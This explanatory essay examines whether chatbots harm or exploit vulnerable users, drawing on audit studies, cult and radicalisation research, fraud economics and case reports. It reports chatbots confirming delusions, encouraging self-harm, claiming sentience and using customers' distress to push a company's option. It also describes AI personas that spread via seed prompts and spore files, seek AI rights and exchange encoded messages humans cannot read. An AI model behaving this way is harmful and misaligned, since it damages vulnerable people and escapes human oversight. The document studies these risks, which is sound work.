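Several studies from 2026 test how chatbots respond to people who are unwell. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis, mania or depression. Each user also had one of six aims, such as getting a false belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. Another model scored the behaviour of nine chatbots across 810 conversations, from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

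Higher scores are worse, and they were highest with simulated users who had psychosis or mania. They also rose as conversations went on. Scores were significantly lower in a control experiment, where psychologically healthy users pursued the same six aims. Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, close to the best possible score, and GPT-5 came next at 3.02. Because the researchers instructed the simulated users to provoke failures, these scores measure how badly a chatbot can behave under pressure rather than how often it does so in ordinary use.

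A chatbot that agrees with everyone would also produce the gap between vulnerable and healthy users, so the gap alone is not evidence of targeting. Agreeing with a healthy woman who says she deserves a holiday does no harm, but the same agreeableness could ruin a manic woman who says she should spend her savings on a business she dreamed up last night. Weilnhammer and colleagues similarly explain that supportive behaviour becomes dangerous when it reinforces the user's particular vulnerability.

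*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) made a tighter comparison by simulating the same people becoming distressed over 16 turns, once with a delusion and once without. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53–61%. During the most dangerous phase, when users mentioned harming themselves or others, one of the smaller models (OLMo-3-7B) directed users to help in 37.2% of replies if they had no delusion, but in only 8.3% if they did.

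When Aquilina and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's distress before replying, even the worst models recognised it about as often when the user was delusional as when they were not. If these models were exploiting distress, signs of vulnerability would steer them toward the harmful answer. The results instead suggest that they gave worse answers because they kept accepting the user's premises. The longer a weak model had gone along with a delusion, the less likely it was to direct the user to help. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 offered help more often when the user was delusional, so they treated these users differently, but in a protective way.

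Such failures also appear in records of real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had experienced delusions and reported psychological harm. Most of the chats with an identifiable model were with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. They discouraged violence after only 16.7% of violent messages. The paper gives two different figures, 17% and 33.3%, for how often they encouraged it.

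After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbots were 7.4 times as likely to express it themselves in the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that they were sentient. Conversations also tended to continue for much longer after either side expressed romantic interest. A model that had learned to keep lonely people talking might behave this way, but so might one that imitates the tone of whoever is writing. All 19 people in the study had come to harm, so it can't show how the same chatbots would have answered someone less vulnerable who flirted with them.

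*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed extracts from 18 of these users' conversations to newer models. Each model received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote its own reply. The rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious, was 86.2% in the original replies, 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and about 70% for one version of Grok 4.20.

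The drop from 86.2% exaggerates the progress, because the researchers chose extracts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they gave the same extracts to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was only 50.3%. The difference is partly regression to the mean, but the replay also lacked the original product's memory and hidden instructions. Comparing 50.3% with 15.6% is a fairer measure of how much OpenAI's models have improved.

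Conversation length also matters. With 350 earlier messages added to the extract, models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0% without them. Testing only short conversations will therefore make a model look safer than it is for the people who talk to it most. But the replay has no comparison group of less vulnerable users, so it measures how badly models respond but can't show whether they single anyone out.

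### Telling exploitation from a bad response

A model that merely responds badly to vulnerable people is reacting to what they write, and would give the same answer to a healthy person who typed the same words. A model that has learned to exploit vulnerable people gives a worse answer to the same request when the person asking seems susceptible, because the worse answer earns approval or serves some other goal. A tester can distinguish the two by extending the basic test for learned targeting to vary both the signs of vulnerability and whether a worse answer would benefit the model.

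Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, did this with customer-service chatbots. In one example, a customer who is very short of money can have either a $420 refund from an airline or a $150 travel voucher, and asks the chatbot which to choose. With no further instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the company's hidden instructions told it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. The researchers compared such customers with others who asked the same question but said that money was not an issue. They then calculated

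$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

where $e$ is the share of replies that use the customer's stated situation to push the option the company wants. If the hidden goal makes the chatbot pushier with everyone to the same degree, $\tau$ is zero. If it makes the chatbot exploit vulnerable customers more than others, $\tau$ is positive.

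Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or lack of money in this way. When the goal was stated openly, $\tau$ averaged 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for lack of money across the nine open models. For the newest Gemini model tested, the figures were 19.4 and 21.6. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, and customers who said they knew little about the subject were slightly less likely to face this pressure than those who said they knew a lot. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever promoted the company's option, so a model can resist such instructions.

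These results are strong evidence that many models *can* turn a disclosed weakness against a customer when somebody gives them a reason to. They don't show that training on approval has already given deployed chatbots such a reason. To test for that, a developer could replace the hidden goal with the training itself, by giving identical requests to the model before and after training on user approval. The table shows some made-up results, as the percentage of harmful replies:

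| What happened in training | No signs of vulnerability | Signs of vulnerability | Difference between the increases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changed; the model already responded badly | 5% → 5% | 20% → 20% | 0 points |
| The bar dropped equally for everyone | 5% → 15% | 20% → 41% | 11 points |
| The model learned to exploit | 5% → 5% | 20% → 40% | 20 points |

The middle row shows how a tester could mistake a general increase in harmful replies for targeting. It is based on the assumption that a model gives a harmful reply whenever its readiness to do so exceeds some threshold, and that this readiness follows a bell curve across cases. If training lowers the threshold by the same amount for everyone, harmful replies increase more among vulnerable users, because more of their cases were already close to it. So a positive difference isn't enough to prove targeting, especially if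 answers to other users have become worse too.

A better test is to change which users give the rewards and see whether the model harms different users as a result. The experiment with favourite colours did this. Liking red doesn't make a person harder to advise, so the model could only have learned to mistreat users who liked red from their approval. A developer could do something similar with real data by training two copies of a model, one on the real ratings and one on shuffled ratings. The ratings would be shuffled among users who made similar requests and got similar replies, so that vulnerability no longer predicted approval. If only the first copy gave vulnerable users worse answers to identical requests, it must have learned to do so from their approval.

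No published study appears to have run this comparison on a deployed chatbot, and outsiders can't run it because they don't have the ratings or earlier versions of the model. They can vary the signs of vulnerability in their own messages, but they have to guess which signs matter. A tester who posed only as gullible users could easily have missed the model that targeted people who liked red.

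## Comparing cults, extremist groups and fraud

Nobody has yet been able to follow chatbots' most susceptible users for decades, so people who think the danger is mainly to a small share of users often point to cults, terrorist groups and email fraudsters. These fail with nearly everyone they approach, yet some of them have wrecked many lives. Much of the support for the argument comes from this comparison, whose value depends on how those groups found their few recruits or victims and whether a chatbot could do the same.

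### From workshop guest to full-time member

In the 1970s, many parents in the West believed that the Unification Church, a religious movement that Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea in 1954, had brainwashed their adult children. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested this theory by tracking more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) reports that 90% of them did not join, and that most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years. A review of her book in The Spectator (1984) said that 10% of guests joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

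The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found much the same in the United States. Of 104 workshop guests, about 30 remained after the first two days, and 9 eventually joined.

How low these success rates are depends on who is counted. Barker's 1,000 guests had already accepted an invitation, while most people whom members stopped in the street presumably had not. If one in 100 people stopped agreed to attend, members approached 100,000 people to gain 40 lasting members, a success rate of 0.04% instead of 4%. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users are more like the people in the street than the workshop guests, so an assessor can't apply the 4% rate to them.

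Critics of the movement thought 4% was alarmingly high. They pointed out that only about 1% of the audience came forward at the evangelist Billy Graham's mass meetings, and that those people then went home to their families and jobs. The Unification Church's recruits gave up careers to sell flowers and hand out tracts, and many married someone Moon had chosen for them.

Even so, the movement remained tiny. Barker put its British membership at fewer than 150, when many people believed it had tens or hundreds of thousands. If 100 people joined each year and membership held steady at 150, the average recruit stayed for 18 months. People overestimated the numbers partly because members spent long hours recruiting in public. Students in British Columbia told Barker that the province had hundreds of members, but she found that it had four. In *The Unification Church*, Barker (2018) adds that converts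 were more likely to be counted than people who had left. News stories about chatbot users could mislead in the same way, because reporters are more likely to cover breakdowns than quiet recoveries.

In one respect, these figures are better evidence of influence than most of the clinical cases. Many people become psychotic without using a chatbot, but hardly anyone becomes a follower of Moon without meeting his followers. So nearly all of the 100 who joined did so because they were recruited, although some might otherwise have joined a different movement.

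### What distinguished those who joined

*The Making of a Moonie*, Barker's study of the Unification Church, compared members with workshop guests who had not joined. The guests who seemed most obviously vulnerable often didn't join, or soon left. Western converts were disproportionately young, well educated and middle class. According to Barker, the movement offered them something they felt, or could easily be led to feel, was missing from their lives. For many, that included its religious teaching.

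Galanter's results suggest that ties to other people mattered more than belief. Guests who dropped out late felt about as close to the group as those who joined and accepted its teachings to a similar degree, but they had stronger ties to people outside it.

The workshops also put guests under strong social pressure. The Spectator describes hosts who never left a guest alone and showered them with compliments. Barker was once told in Liverpool that she had a beautiful nose. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes a three-day workshop in California that she attended under an assumed identity. She saw none of the brainwashing techniques she had expected, but she was struck by how subtly and powerfully the members influenced her. Galanter also reported that the movement recruited about half of its new members by deception in the early 1970s.

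So a susceptible person was often an ordinary person who heard the right message at the right time and had few outside ties to hold them back. A screening questionnaire about mental illness would have missed most of these people. Overestimating the movement's power also did harm. Some parents believed its hold was irreversible and paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their children. Most of these children would probably have left anyway, but Barker saw many of them return more fanatical than before.

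### Why most people with extreme opinions never act

Joining the Unification Church was at least a visible act. Terrorism researchers face a further problem, because far more people express support for violence than commit it. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) therefore describe opinion and action as two separate pyramids.

The opinion pyramid has people with no interest in a cause at the bottom. Above them are sympathisers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and at the top people who feel personally obliged to commit it. The action pyramid has people who do nothing at the bottom, then activists who stay within the law, then people who break it, and at the top terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and someone high in one may be low in the other.

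Polls suggest that far more people hold radical opinions than act on them. At least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain, or about 50,000 adults in each country, said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that perhaps hundreds took jihadist action. If 500 did, and all of them held radical opinions, 1% of people with those opinions acted on them. If half of the 500 acted for other reasons, such as revenge, status or love for a friend who was already involved, the figure drops to 0.5%.

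Holding an opinion doesn't give someone the means or the opportunity to act on it. Humam al-Balawi, who later bombed a CIA base in Afghanistan, wrote violent jihadist posts for months but didn't act until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman studied 172 participants in anti-Western jihad and found that friends and relatives were key to how they became involved. Most foreign fighters who went to Iraq travelled in small groups.

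The usual signs of vulnerability are poor predictors of who will act. Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 convicted terrorists with 28 radicals who had not turned to violence. Both groups had experienced some social exclusion and distrusted the government, and many people in both had gone through an identity crisis. The terrorists more often came from circles where peers pressured one another toward violence and violence brought status. Studying only the terrorists would have made exclusion and identity crises look like warning signs, even though the peaceful radicals shared them.

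A change in belief caused by chatbots therefore can't simply be converted into a number of attacks. Suppose that chatbots added 5,000 people to the 50,000 who justify suicide bombing. If the new ones acted as often as the others, there would be about 50 more violent people. But if the chatbots changed only their opinions, and gave them no comrades, means or opportunity, there might be hardly any. A chatbot could also contribute to violence by helping someone act on a grudge, without making their politics more extreme. An experiment that measured only opinions would miss that effect.

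Lone attackers look like the closest match for a solitary chatbot user. McCauley and Moskalenko describe one type of lone attacker as someone with a grievance, few social ties, mental health problems and experience with weapons, who plans the attack. But many people are lonely and depressed, and lone attacks are very rare, so if a classifier flagged lonely and depressed users, almost all of its flags would be false alarms.

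### Whether concentrated exposure shows influence

A small minority also accounts for most exposure to extreme material online. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, combined survey answers with browsing records from 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of alternative and extremist channels came from a small group who had already expressed high resentment about gender and race. Many subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, while non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for them.

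Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, review many similar results:

| Material | Share of people | Their share of the exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremist YouTube channels, 2020 | 6.3% of users | 79.8% |
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter, around the 2016 US election | 1% of users | 80% |
| Vaccine-sceptical content, 2016–2019 | under 1% of Americans | 85% |

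The Russian campaign on Twitter before the 2016 US election shows how hard such figures are to interpret. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked repeated surveys of 1,496 Americans to the posts in their Twitter timelines. Just 1% of respondents received 70% of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10% received 98%. Strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Donald Trump anyway, received about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

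That result is good evidence against a large effect on ordinary voters, who saw little of the campaign. In the last month before the election, the average respondent had about 4 Russian posts a day in their timeline, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. But 1% of 1,496 people is only 15. By the study's totals, each of those 15 had roughly 140 Russian posts a day in their timeline over the whole campaign. If the posts had strongly affected two or three of them, the study would have had little chance of detecting that effect.

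As with daily chatbot use, lopsided exposure could in principle concentrate harm on a few people whose minds are no different from anyone else's. If 1% of users get 70% of the exposure, each of them gets about 230 times as much as the average person in the other 99%. If risk rose in proportion to exposure, that 1% would suffer 70% of the harm, but exposure figures can't show whether risk does rise that way.

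There is good evidence that much of the concentration comes from prior interest. The resentful YouTube viewers had expressed their resentment earlier, and people choose to subscribe. When the right-wing social network Parler went offline in 2021, its users' total consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because they moved to similar sites. In another study that Budak and colleagues cite, researchers gave bots the YouTube histories of real people. Bots that then followed the site's recommendations saw less partisan material than the people did.

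But a subscription may also result from earlier influence. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), which reports YouTube experiments, says of Chen and colleagues' findings that recommendations might still have first introduced viewers to the channels. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022) found that six of seven studies implicated the recommendation system in pathways to extremist content. One of them found such content within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism. This shows that a path existed but not how often people took it, which browsing records measure.

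If 1,000 viewers had identical tastes, and each extremist video they watched made them more likely to watch another, the few who happened to see one early would end up doing most of the viewing. The final figures could look the same as if those few had been drawn to extremism from the start. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to measure people's attitudes before they first see the material, or randomly vary who sees it.

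The material can still harm people who were already interested in it. Someone who already resents women or immigrants may not become much more resentful, but the material might move them to act. Budak and colleagues argue that the risk of real-world harm is greatest among the heaviest consumers, and want platforms to measure their exposure as well as the typical user's.

Prior interest can matter even more with chatbots. A YouTube viewer can watch only the extremist videos that somebody has made, but a sycophantic chatbot can produce endless support for whatever belief a user brings to it. For example, a man who suspects his neighbours can discuss them with a chatbot every night, even though he won't find a YouTube channel about them.

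### Fraud when susceptible people are rare

Audiences find extremist channels themselves. Someone who instead goes looking for susceptible people also spends resources on the unsusceptible people they approach. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) presents a simple model of this problem.

Of $N$ people, a share $d$ would yield a net gain $G$ if a fraudster pursued them. Everyone else yields nothing and costs $C$ in wasted effort. If the fraudster pursues a share $t$ of the susceptible people and a share $f$ of the others, the expected profit is

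$$R = N\,[\,d\,t\,G - (1-d)\,f\,C\,]$$

This has the same form as the reward calculation for a chatbot that learns to target gameable users, with money in place of thumbs-up. If the fraudster can't tell people apart and pursues everyone, the attack pays only if

$$d > \frac{C}{G + C}$$

When 1% of people are susceptible, the gain from each must be more than 99 times the cost of a wasted attempt.

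A fraudster can earn more by picking likely targets, but this gets much harder as susceptible people become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, 2,000 people out of 200 million are susceptible, and each is worth 100 times the cost of an attempt. Shown one susceptible person and one other, the fraudster picks out the susceptible one 90% of the time. His most profitable strategy still reaches only 80 of the 2,000. The other 96% escape because pursuing them would also mean pursuing too many people who would never pay.

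The fraudster also can't easily get better at judging who is susceptible. He needs many examples of susceptible people to learn from, and he can't afford to find them while such people are rare.

Herley uses the model to explain why scam emails tell absurd stories about West African fortunes. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with people who reply takes work. A ridiculous story puts off people who would reply and later back out, leaving mostly those who are likely to pay. A more believable story would attract more victims but lower the profit.

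Suppose a fraudster emails one million people, of whom 100 are susceptible, and gains $2,000 from each victim. A believable story gets replies from 90 of the susceptible people and 1% of the others. An absurd one gets replies from 50 of the susceptible people and 0.1% of the others. The table shows the profit when each wasted correspondence costs $20 of a person's time, and when an automated system brings this down to 2 cents:

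| Whom the fraudster pursues | Profit at $20 each | Profit at 2 cents each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | −$19.8 million | +$180,000 |
| People who answer a believable story | −$20,000 | +$179,800 |
| People who answer an absurd story | +$80,000 | +$99,980 |

When pursuing each person costs $20, only the absurd story is profitable, and half of the susceptible people are safe because they don't answer it. When the cost falls to 2 cents, every approach is profitable and the absurd story becomes the least profitable. Pursuing everyone is then worthwhile even if only about 1 in 100,000 people are susceptible, compared with about 1 in 100 at the higher cost.

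Reducing the effort that conversation takes therefore changes who is at risk. Fraud victims may look exceptionally gullible partly because corresponding with each target took so much effort that fraudsters had reason to filter out everyone else. If filtering stops being worthwhile, fraudsters can also pursue people who are only somewhat trusting, and the susceptible minority grows even though no one has become more trusting. An assessor who estimates the size of that minority from past fraud victims will then underestimate it.

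In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) argues that criminals who attack huge populations need either costs that grow more slowly than the number of people attacked or an efficient way to find the right targets. Automated conversation could help with both, because a fraudster loses little time or money on each mistake and can learn from far more attempts.

But conversation is only part of the cost. Fraudsters must still recruit and manage people to move money out of stolen bank accounts, as the 2012 paper notes. Herley also treats the risk of arrest as negligible. Suppose one wrong target in 1,000 reports the fraud, and each report costs the fraudster $50,000 in closed accounts and lost work. That adds $50 to the average cost of a wrong target, more than the $20 automation saved. Pursuing everyone would then be profitable only if more than 2.4% of people were susceptible. How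 much automation helps a fraudster therefore depends heavily on how often people notice and report the fraud.

None of these costs is an obstacle for an ordinary chatbot that harms some users by accident. The company also wants customers who aren't susceptible, and susceptible people come to the chatbot without being recruited.

### What carries over to chatbots

Self-selection carries over most clearly to chatbots. Workshop guests chose to attend, YouTube viewers chose to subscribe, and people choose to keep talking to a chatbot. Each choice narrows the group to people who are more open to the influence. Low cost per contact also carries over, and chatbots reduce it further because they can spend hours with one person for less money than any human recruiter could. Personalising arguments has added little to average persuasion, so an operator recruiting with chatbots would probably gain more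 from the low cost than from tailoring.

Isolation matters in both cases, but a chatbot could either deepen it or relieve it. McCauley and Moskalenko explain that a group's norms grow stronger when its members have nobody else to turn to. They use the term "unfreezing" for when someone loses social ties, for example through bereavement or moving away from home, and becomes open to new people and ideas. A grieving user who talks mainly to a chatbot may be in that position. However, even one dissenter can protect people from group pressure. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, participants went along with a group's obviously wrong answer about a third of the time, but only 5–10% of the time if one other person disagreed with the group. A chatbot that politely disagrees could be that dissenter for somebody whose friends all share a conspiracy theory.

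The gradual commitment seen in extremist groups only partly resembles what happens to AI users. People usually move toward terrorism in small steps, such as from legal protest to carrying messages and then to violence. Each step requires some sacrifice and ties them more closely to others who have taken it. A user's beliefs can also grow more extreme from one conversation to the next, but typing requires no sacrifice and can stay secret. The resemblance becomes much closer once the user starts to give up medication, money or friends.

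Group pressure may not carry over to chatbots at all. The Unification Church's guests ate, slept and talked among members, and violent radicals had friends whose respect they could lose. Someone can close a chatbot without disappointing anybody, although people who are attached to an AI companion may not feel that way. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) calls for more attention to what people believe the wider public thinks, because this can encourage or discourage violence. A chatbot could mislead a user about public opinion without belonging to any group, by assuring them that many others secretly agree with them.

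Chatbot users who develop delusions also usually lack a shared cause. A few hundred terrorists or 150 missionaries matter because they want the same thing and can divide the work. If a chatbot convinces 1,000 people of 1,000 different things, each of them may be seriously harmed, but they do not form an organisation. Users who promote the same AI persona are a possible exception. For most of the others, the comparison with cults is much better support for a claim that the users themselves are harmed than for a claim that they have collective power.

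The last missing element is a recruiter with a goal. A human recruiter decides whom to invite back and notices when someone hesitates. A chatbot that merely agrees with its users may lead them to harmful beliefs or actions, but not reliably to any particular ones. An extremist group that ran its own chatbot could supply both the goal and the shared cause, and refer promising users to human members.

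There is some evidence that a chatbot can try to recruit people. In January 2024 Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, described posing as an ordinary user of Character.AI, where people create chatbot characters. One character, presented as a leader of the Islamic State group, tried to recruit him. But Hall's account doesn't show that the group created the character or that anyone joined because of it. Estimating the danger would require figures like Barker's: how many people talked to such a character, how many came back, how many then contacted a human member, and how many of those did anything for the group.

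## Tracing the route from affected users to serious harm

Most people whom a chatbot has made delusional or dependent act alone, if they act at all. To judge how much harm they could do, an assessor has to choose a route to harm and work out how many people it takes, what each must do, and whether anybody has done it yet. Four routes come up most often: many separate personal harms, violence by a few people, influence over someone with sensitive access, and a committed following that protects or promotes an AI system.

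### Many separate personal harms

Serious personal harm can involve just one person. Someone can stop taking medication, spend their savings or attempt suicide without a plan, an accomplice or a special position. A chatbot also doesn't have to steer anyone toward a particular act, because many different acts can ruin a life.

This route has the best evidence. Besides the clinical records from Tennessee and Denmark, there are many press reports. *AI-Induced Psychosis* collects some of them on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI. In one case, a woman who had been managing her schizophrenia well went into crisis after ChatGPT convinced her that she had been misdiagnosed and should stop her medication. In another, ChatGPT told a man to stop taking medication that was controlling his anxiety and sleep problems.

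Such reports show that the route exists, but the order of events matters here too. Pharmacy records could show whether the woman stopped collecting her prescriptions before she discussed her diagnosis with ChatGPT.

The total is much harder to estimate. *Manipulating Minds* (Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer, 2025), a report for the think tank RAND, examined the security implications of AI-induced psychosis. It found 49 documented cases, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*. HSToday's summary of the report, *AI-Induced Psychosis*, explains that even a slight rise in suicides and violent crime would do serious harm if it continued for years across the whole US population.

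If a country had 50,000 suicides a year and chatbots raised that number by 1%, 500 more people would die each year, about ten times RAND's 49 cases. The increase would be hard to detect in national statistics because suicide totals often change by more than 1% from year to year. So neither the short list of documented cases nor a flat national trend rules out a large number of deaths linked to chatbots.

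### Violence by a few

One person may also be enough to commit serious violence, but that person has to choose a target, get a weapon, reach the target and go through with the attack. A chatbot could affect some of these steps and not others.

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a loaded crossbow in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He told them he was there to kill the Queen. He had been having long conversations with Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. The court record is less clear-cut than HSToday's description of the case as "a perfect example" of the dangers of AI-induced psychosis.

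*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives the fullest account. Chail said he wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British-led troops killed Indian civilians. He came up with the plan in early 2021 and applied for military and police jobs partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December, so the chatbot can't have given him the idea or led him to buy the weapon.

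The chatbot may have strengthened his resolve. When he said he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, according to HSToday. When he asked on 22 December whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him that this would be all right. It also agreed that the two of them would be united in death, a prospect he later described to a psychiatrist as quite a big motivation.

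But on 11 December the chatbot had also told Chail that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer, and walked up to an officer. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail had abandoned the plan.

Two psychiatrists gave evidence about the chatbot's influence. One, who was treating Chail, thought his loneliness, depression and suicidal state had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. The other, instructed by the prosecution, did not think Chail was psychotic, but said the chatbot's supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard reported both opinions without deciding how much difference the chatbot had made. He found that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas and had the delusion that he was communicating with an angel through the app. He also found that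 the idea of killing the Queen came before the illness and was not a product of it. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital.

Chail's case is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can turn a peaceful person into an attacker. It is better evidence that a chatbot can become the only confidant of someone already planning an attack, since Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai.

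A Connecticut case looks more like what the public fears. According to HSToday, in August 2025 a 56-year-old man with a history of alcoholism and suicidality killed his mother and then himself. ChatGPT had reportedly agreed with him that she was trying to poison him through his car's air conditioning. If that is accurate, the chatbot supported a delusion about the woman he killed, which links it to the violence much more directly than general encouragement would.

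HSToday describes allegations that the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University used ChatGPT to plan the attack, and that Google's Gemini nearly led a man to carry out a mass attack at Miami International Airport. Both allegations come from press reports and lawsuits, not court findings. 404 Media reports several lawsuits against chatbot companies over suicides, murders and mass shootings. An assessor should distinguish helping someone plan an attack from persuading him to commit one. A man who has already decided to shoot people and asks a chatbot for tactical advice isn't susceptible to manipulation in any useful sense, although the advice may lead to deaths.

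The expected number of attacks depends on how often affected people become violent *because of* the chatbot. If that happened to 1 in 100,000 of the 560,000 ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, there would be about six attacks. Nobody knows the real rate, and it can't be estimated from these cases, because journalists and lawyers found them by looking into violence that had already happened.

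### Influence over someone with sensitive access

Some people's jobs let them do unusual damage. They might control part of a power grid, handle military intelligence or be able to copy the weights of an advanced AI model. Manipulating one such person could be enough to cause serious harm. But the manipulation has to affect someone with the right access, and if somebody else is relying on that person, they also have to take the specific action that's needed.

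Take the same 560,000 people. If 1 in 100,000 has the relevant access, about six of them qualify. If a chatbot, or whoever controls it, could steer 1% of those to a chosen act, the expected number is

$$560{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 0.01 = 0.056$$

or about 0.06. That is roughly a 5% chance that the group contains even one person who has the access and can be steered. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

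| Assumption changed | People with access | Expected number steered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.6 | 0.056 |
| 80,000 people affected (Scott Alexander's higher yearly rate) | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| 7.7 million affected (OpenAI's weekly count over a year, with four-week episodes) | 77 | 0.77 |
| 1 in 1,000 has access | 560 | 5.6 |
| 1 in 10 million has access | 0.056 | 0.00056 |
| 20% can be steered | 5.6 | 1.1 |
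| 1 in 10,000 can be steered | 5.6 | 0.00056 |

The assessment depends on how precisely an assessor can estimate each of the three factors. The number of affected users is uncertain, but surveys and classifier counts provide some evidence to debate. The share with access varies enormously with the definition of access, but once the assessor names a specific act, an employer can count the people able to carry it out. A broad definition also includes people who can do less damage. For example, thousands of employees may be able to leak an embarrassing email, while only a handful can copy a model's weights.

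Unlike the other figures, the 1% for steerability has never been measured. No published case shows a chatbot leading a delusional person with sensitive access to an act that somebody else chose. The true figure could be zero, in which case the size of the user base wouldn't matter. With the other assumptions unchanged, about 18% of the people with access would have to be steerable before the expected number reached one. The result therefore depends mainly on steerability, and an assessor who can't defend a figure for it should give a range that includes zero.

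The calculation also assumes that people with access are as likely to be affected as anyone else. Vetting and steady employment probably make them less likely to be in crisis, though heavy chatbot use could raise the risk for some, such as staff at AI companies. Treyger and colleagues judged that the most plausible cases of accidental delusion would be limited in scale and not concentrated among people in positions to affect national security.

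They were more worried about deliberate targeting, in which an attacker starts with people who have access and then tries to make one of them susceptible. HSToday describes such a scenario from the RAND report, in which an adversary isolates an intelligence officer, exposes the officer to more conspiracy theories and subtle propaganda, and encourages increasingly addictive use of AI. If an attacker tried this on 200 officers with a 0.5% chance of success on each, the expected number of successes would be one, far more than 0.06. But if each officer had a 2% chance of noticing and reporting the attempt, there would be a 98% chance of at least one report.

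A campaign like that also requires control over much of what the officer sees, and probably over the chatbot itself. Treyger and colleagues conclude that technical, practical, psychological, commercial and strategic constraints limit all their scenarios, including those with a severely misaligned AI. Kiplinger reports that RAND considered mass delusion much less likely than the targeting of particular officials or people close to them. Targeting relatives and friends as well gives an attacker more people to try but adds a step, since a deluded husband, for example, still has to influence the wife who has access.

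The nearest public example of this route involved money and connections rather than secrets. Wilkins (2025), in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned*, reported that a prominent investor in OpenAI appeared to have had a mental health breakdown linked to ChatGPT. Influential people are not immune. But the episode alarmed others in the industry, who spoke about it publicly, whereas an attacker would want a secret accomplice to go unnoticed.

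Someone with access could still do damage without being steered. For example, an engineer might shut down a system because of a delusion about it. In that case, the assessor needs the chance that the person does anything seriously damaging, instead of the 1%. Employers already face that risk from mental breakdowns unrelated to AI, so only the increase can be attributed to the chatbot.

### A following that protects or promotes an AI system

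The last route needs many people who want roughly the same thing, but it doesn't depend on any particular person. Each may only have to post messages, sign petitions, pay for a subscription or refuse to switch to another model.

Adele Lopez's 2025 forum essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes what looked like the beginnings of such a following. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and found a pattern that became common in April 2025, mostly among GPT-4o users. A user would announce that their chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious persona, and before long the AI was writing most of the account's posts. The user would then take up a project, often at the persona's suggestion. Some users published "seeds", prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others saved "spores", files that would let the persona continue on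 a different model. Many wrote manifestos, some intended for the training data of future models, and some campaigned for AI rights.

Spirals, recursion and AI consciousness were recurring themes in the writings, and Lopez calls this loose creed Spiralism. In a few exchanges, users passed messages between two AIs in an encoding that people can't read without decoding it. Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user, but stresses that the term doesn't imply intent, since biological parasites don't need intentions either. Lopez favours the explanation that the behaviour mostly emerged without any malicious plan.

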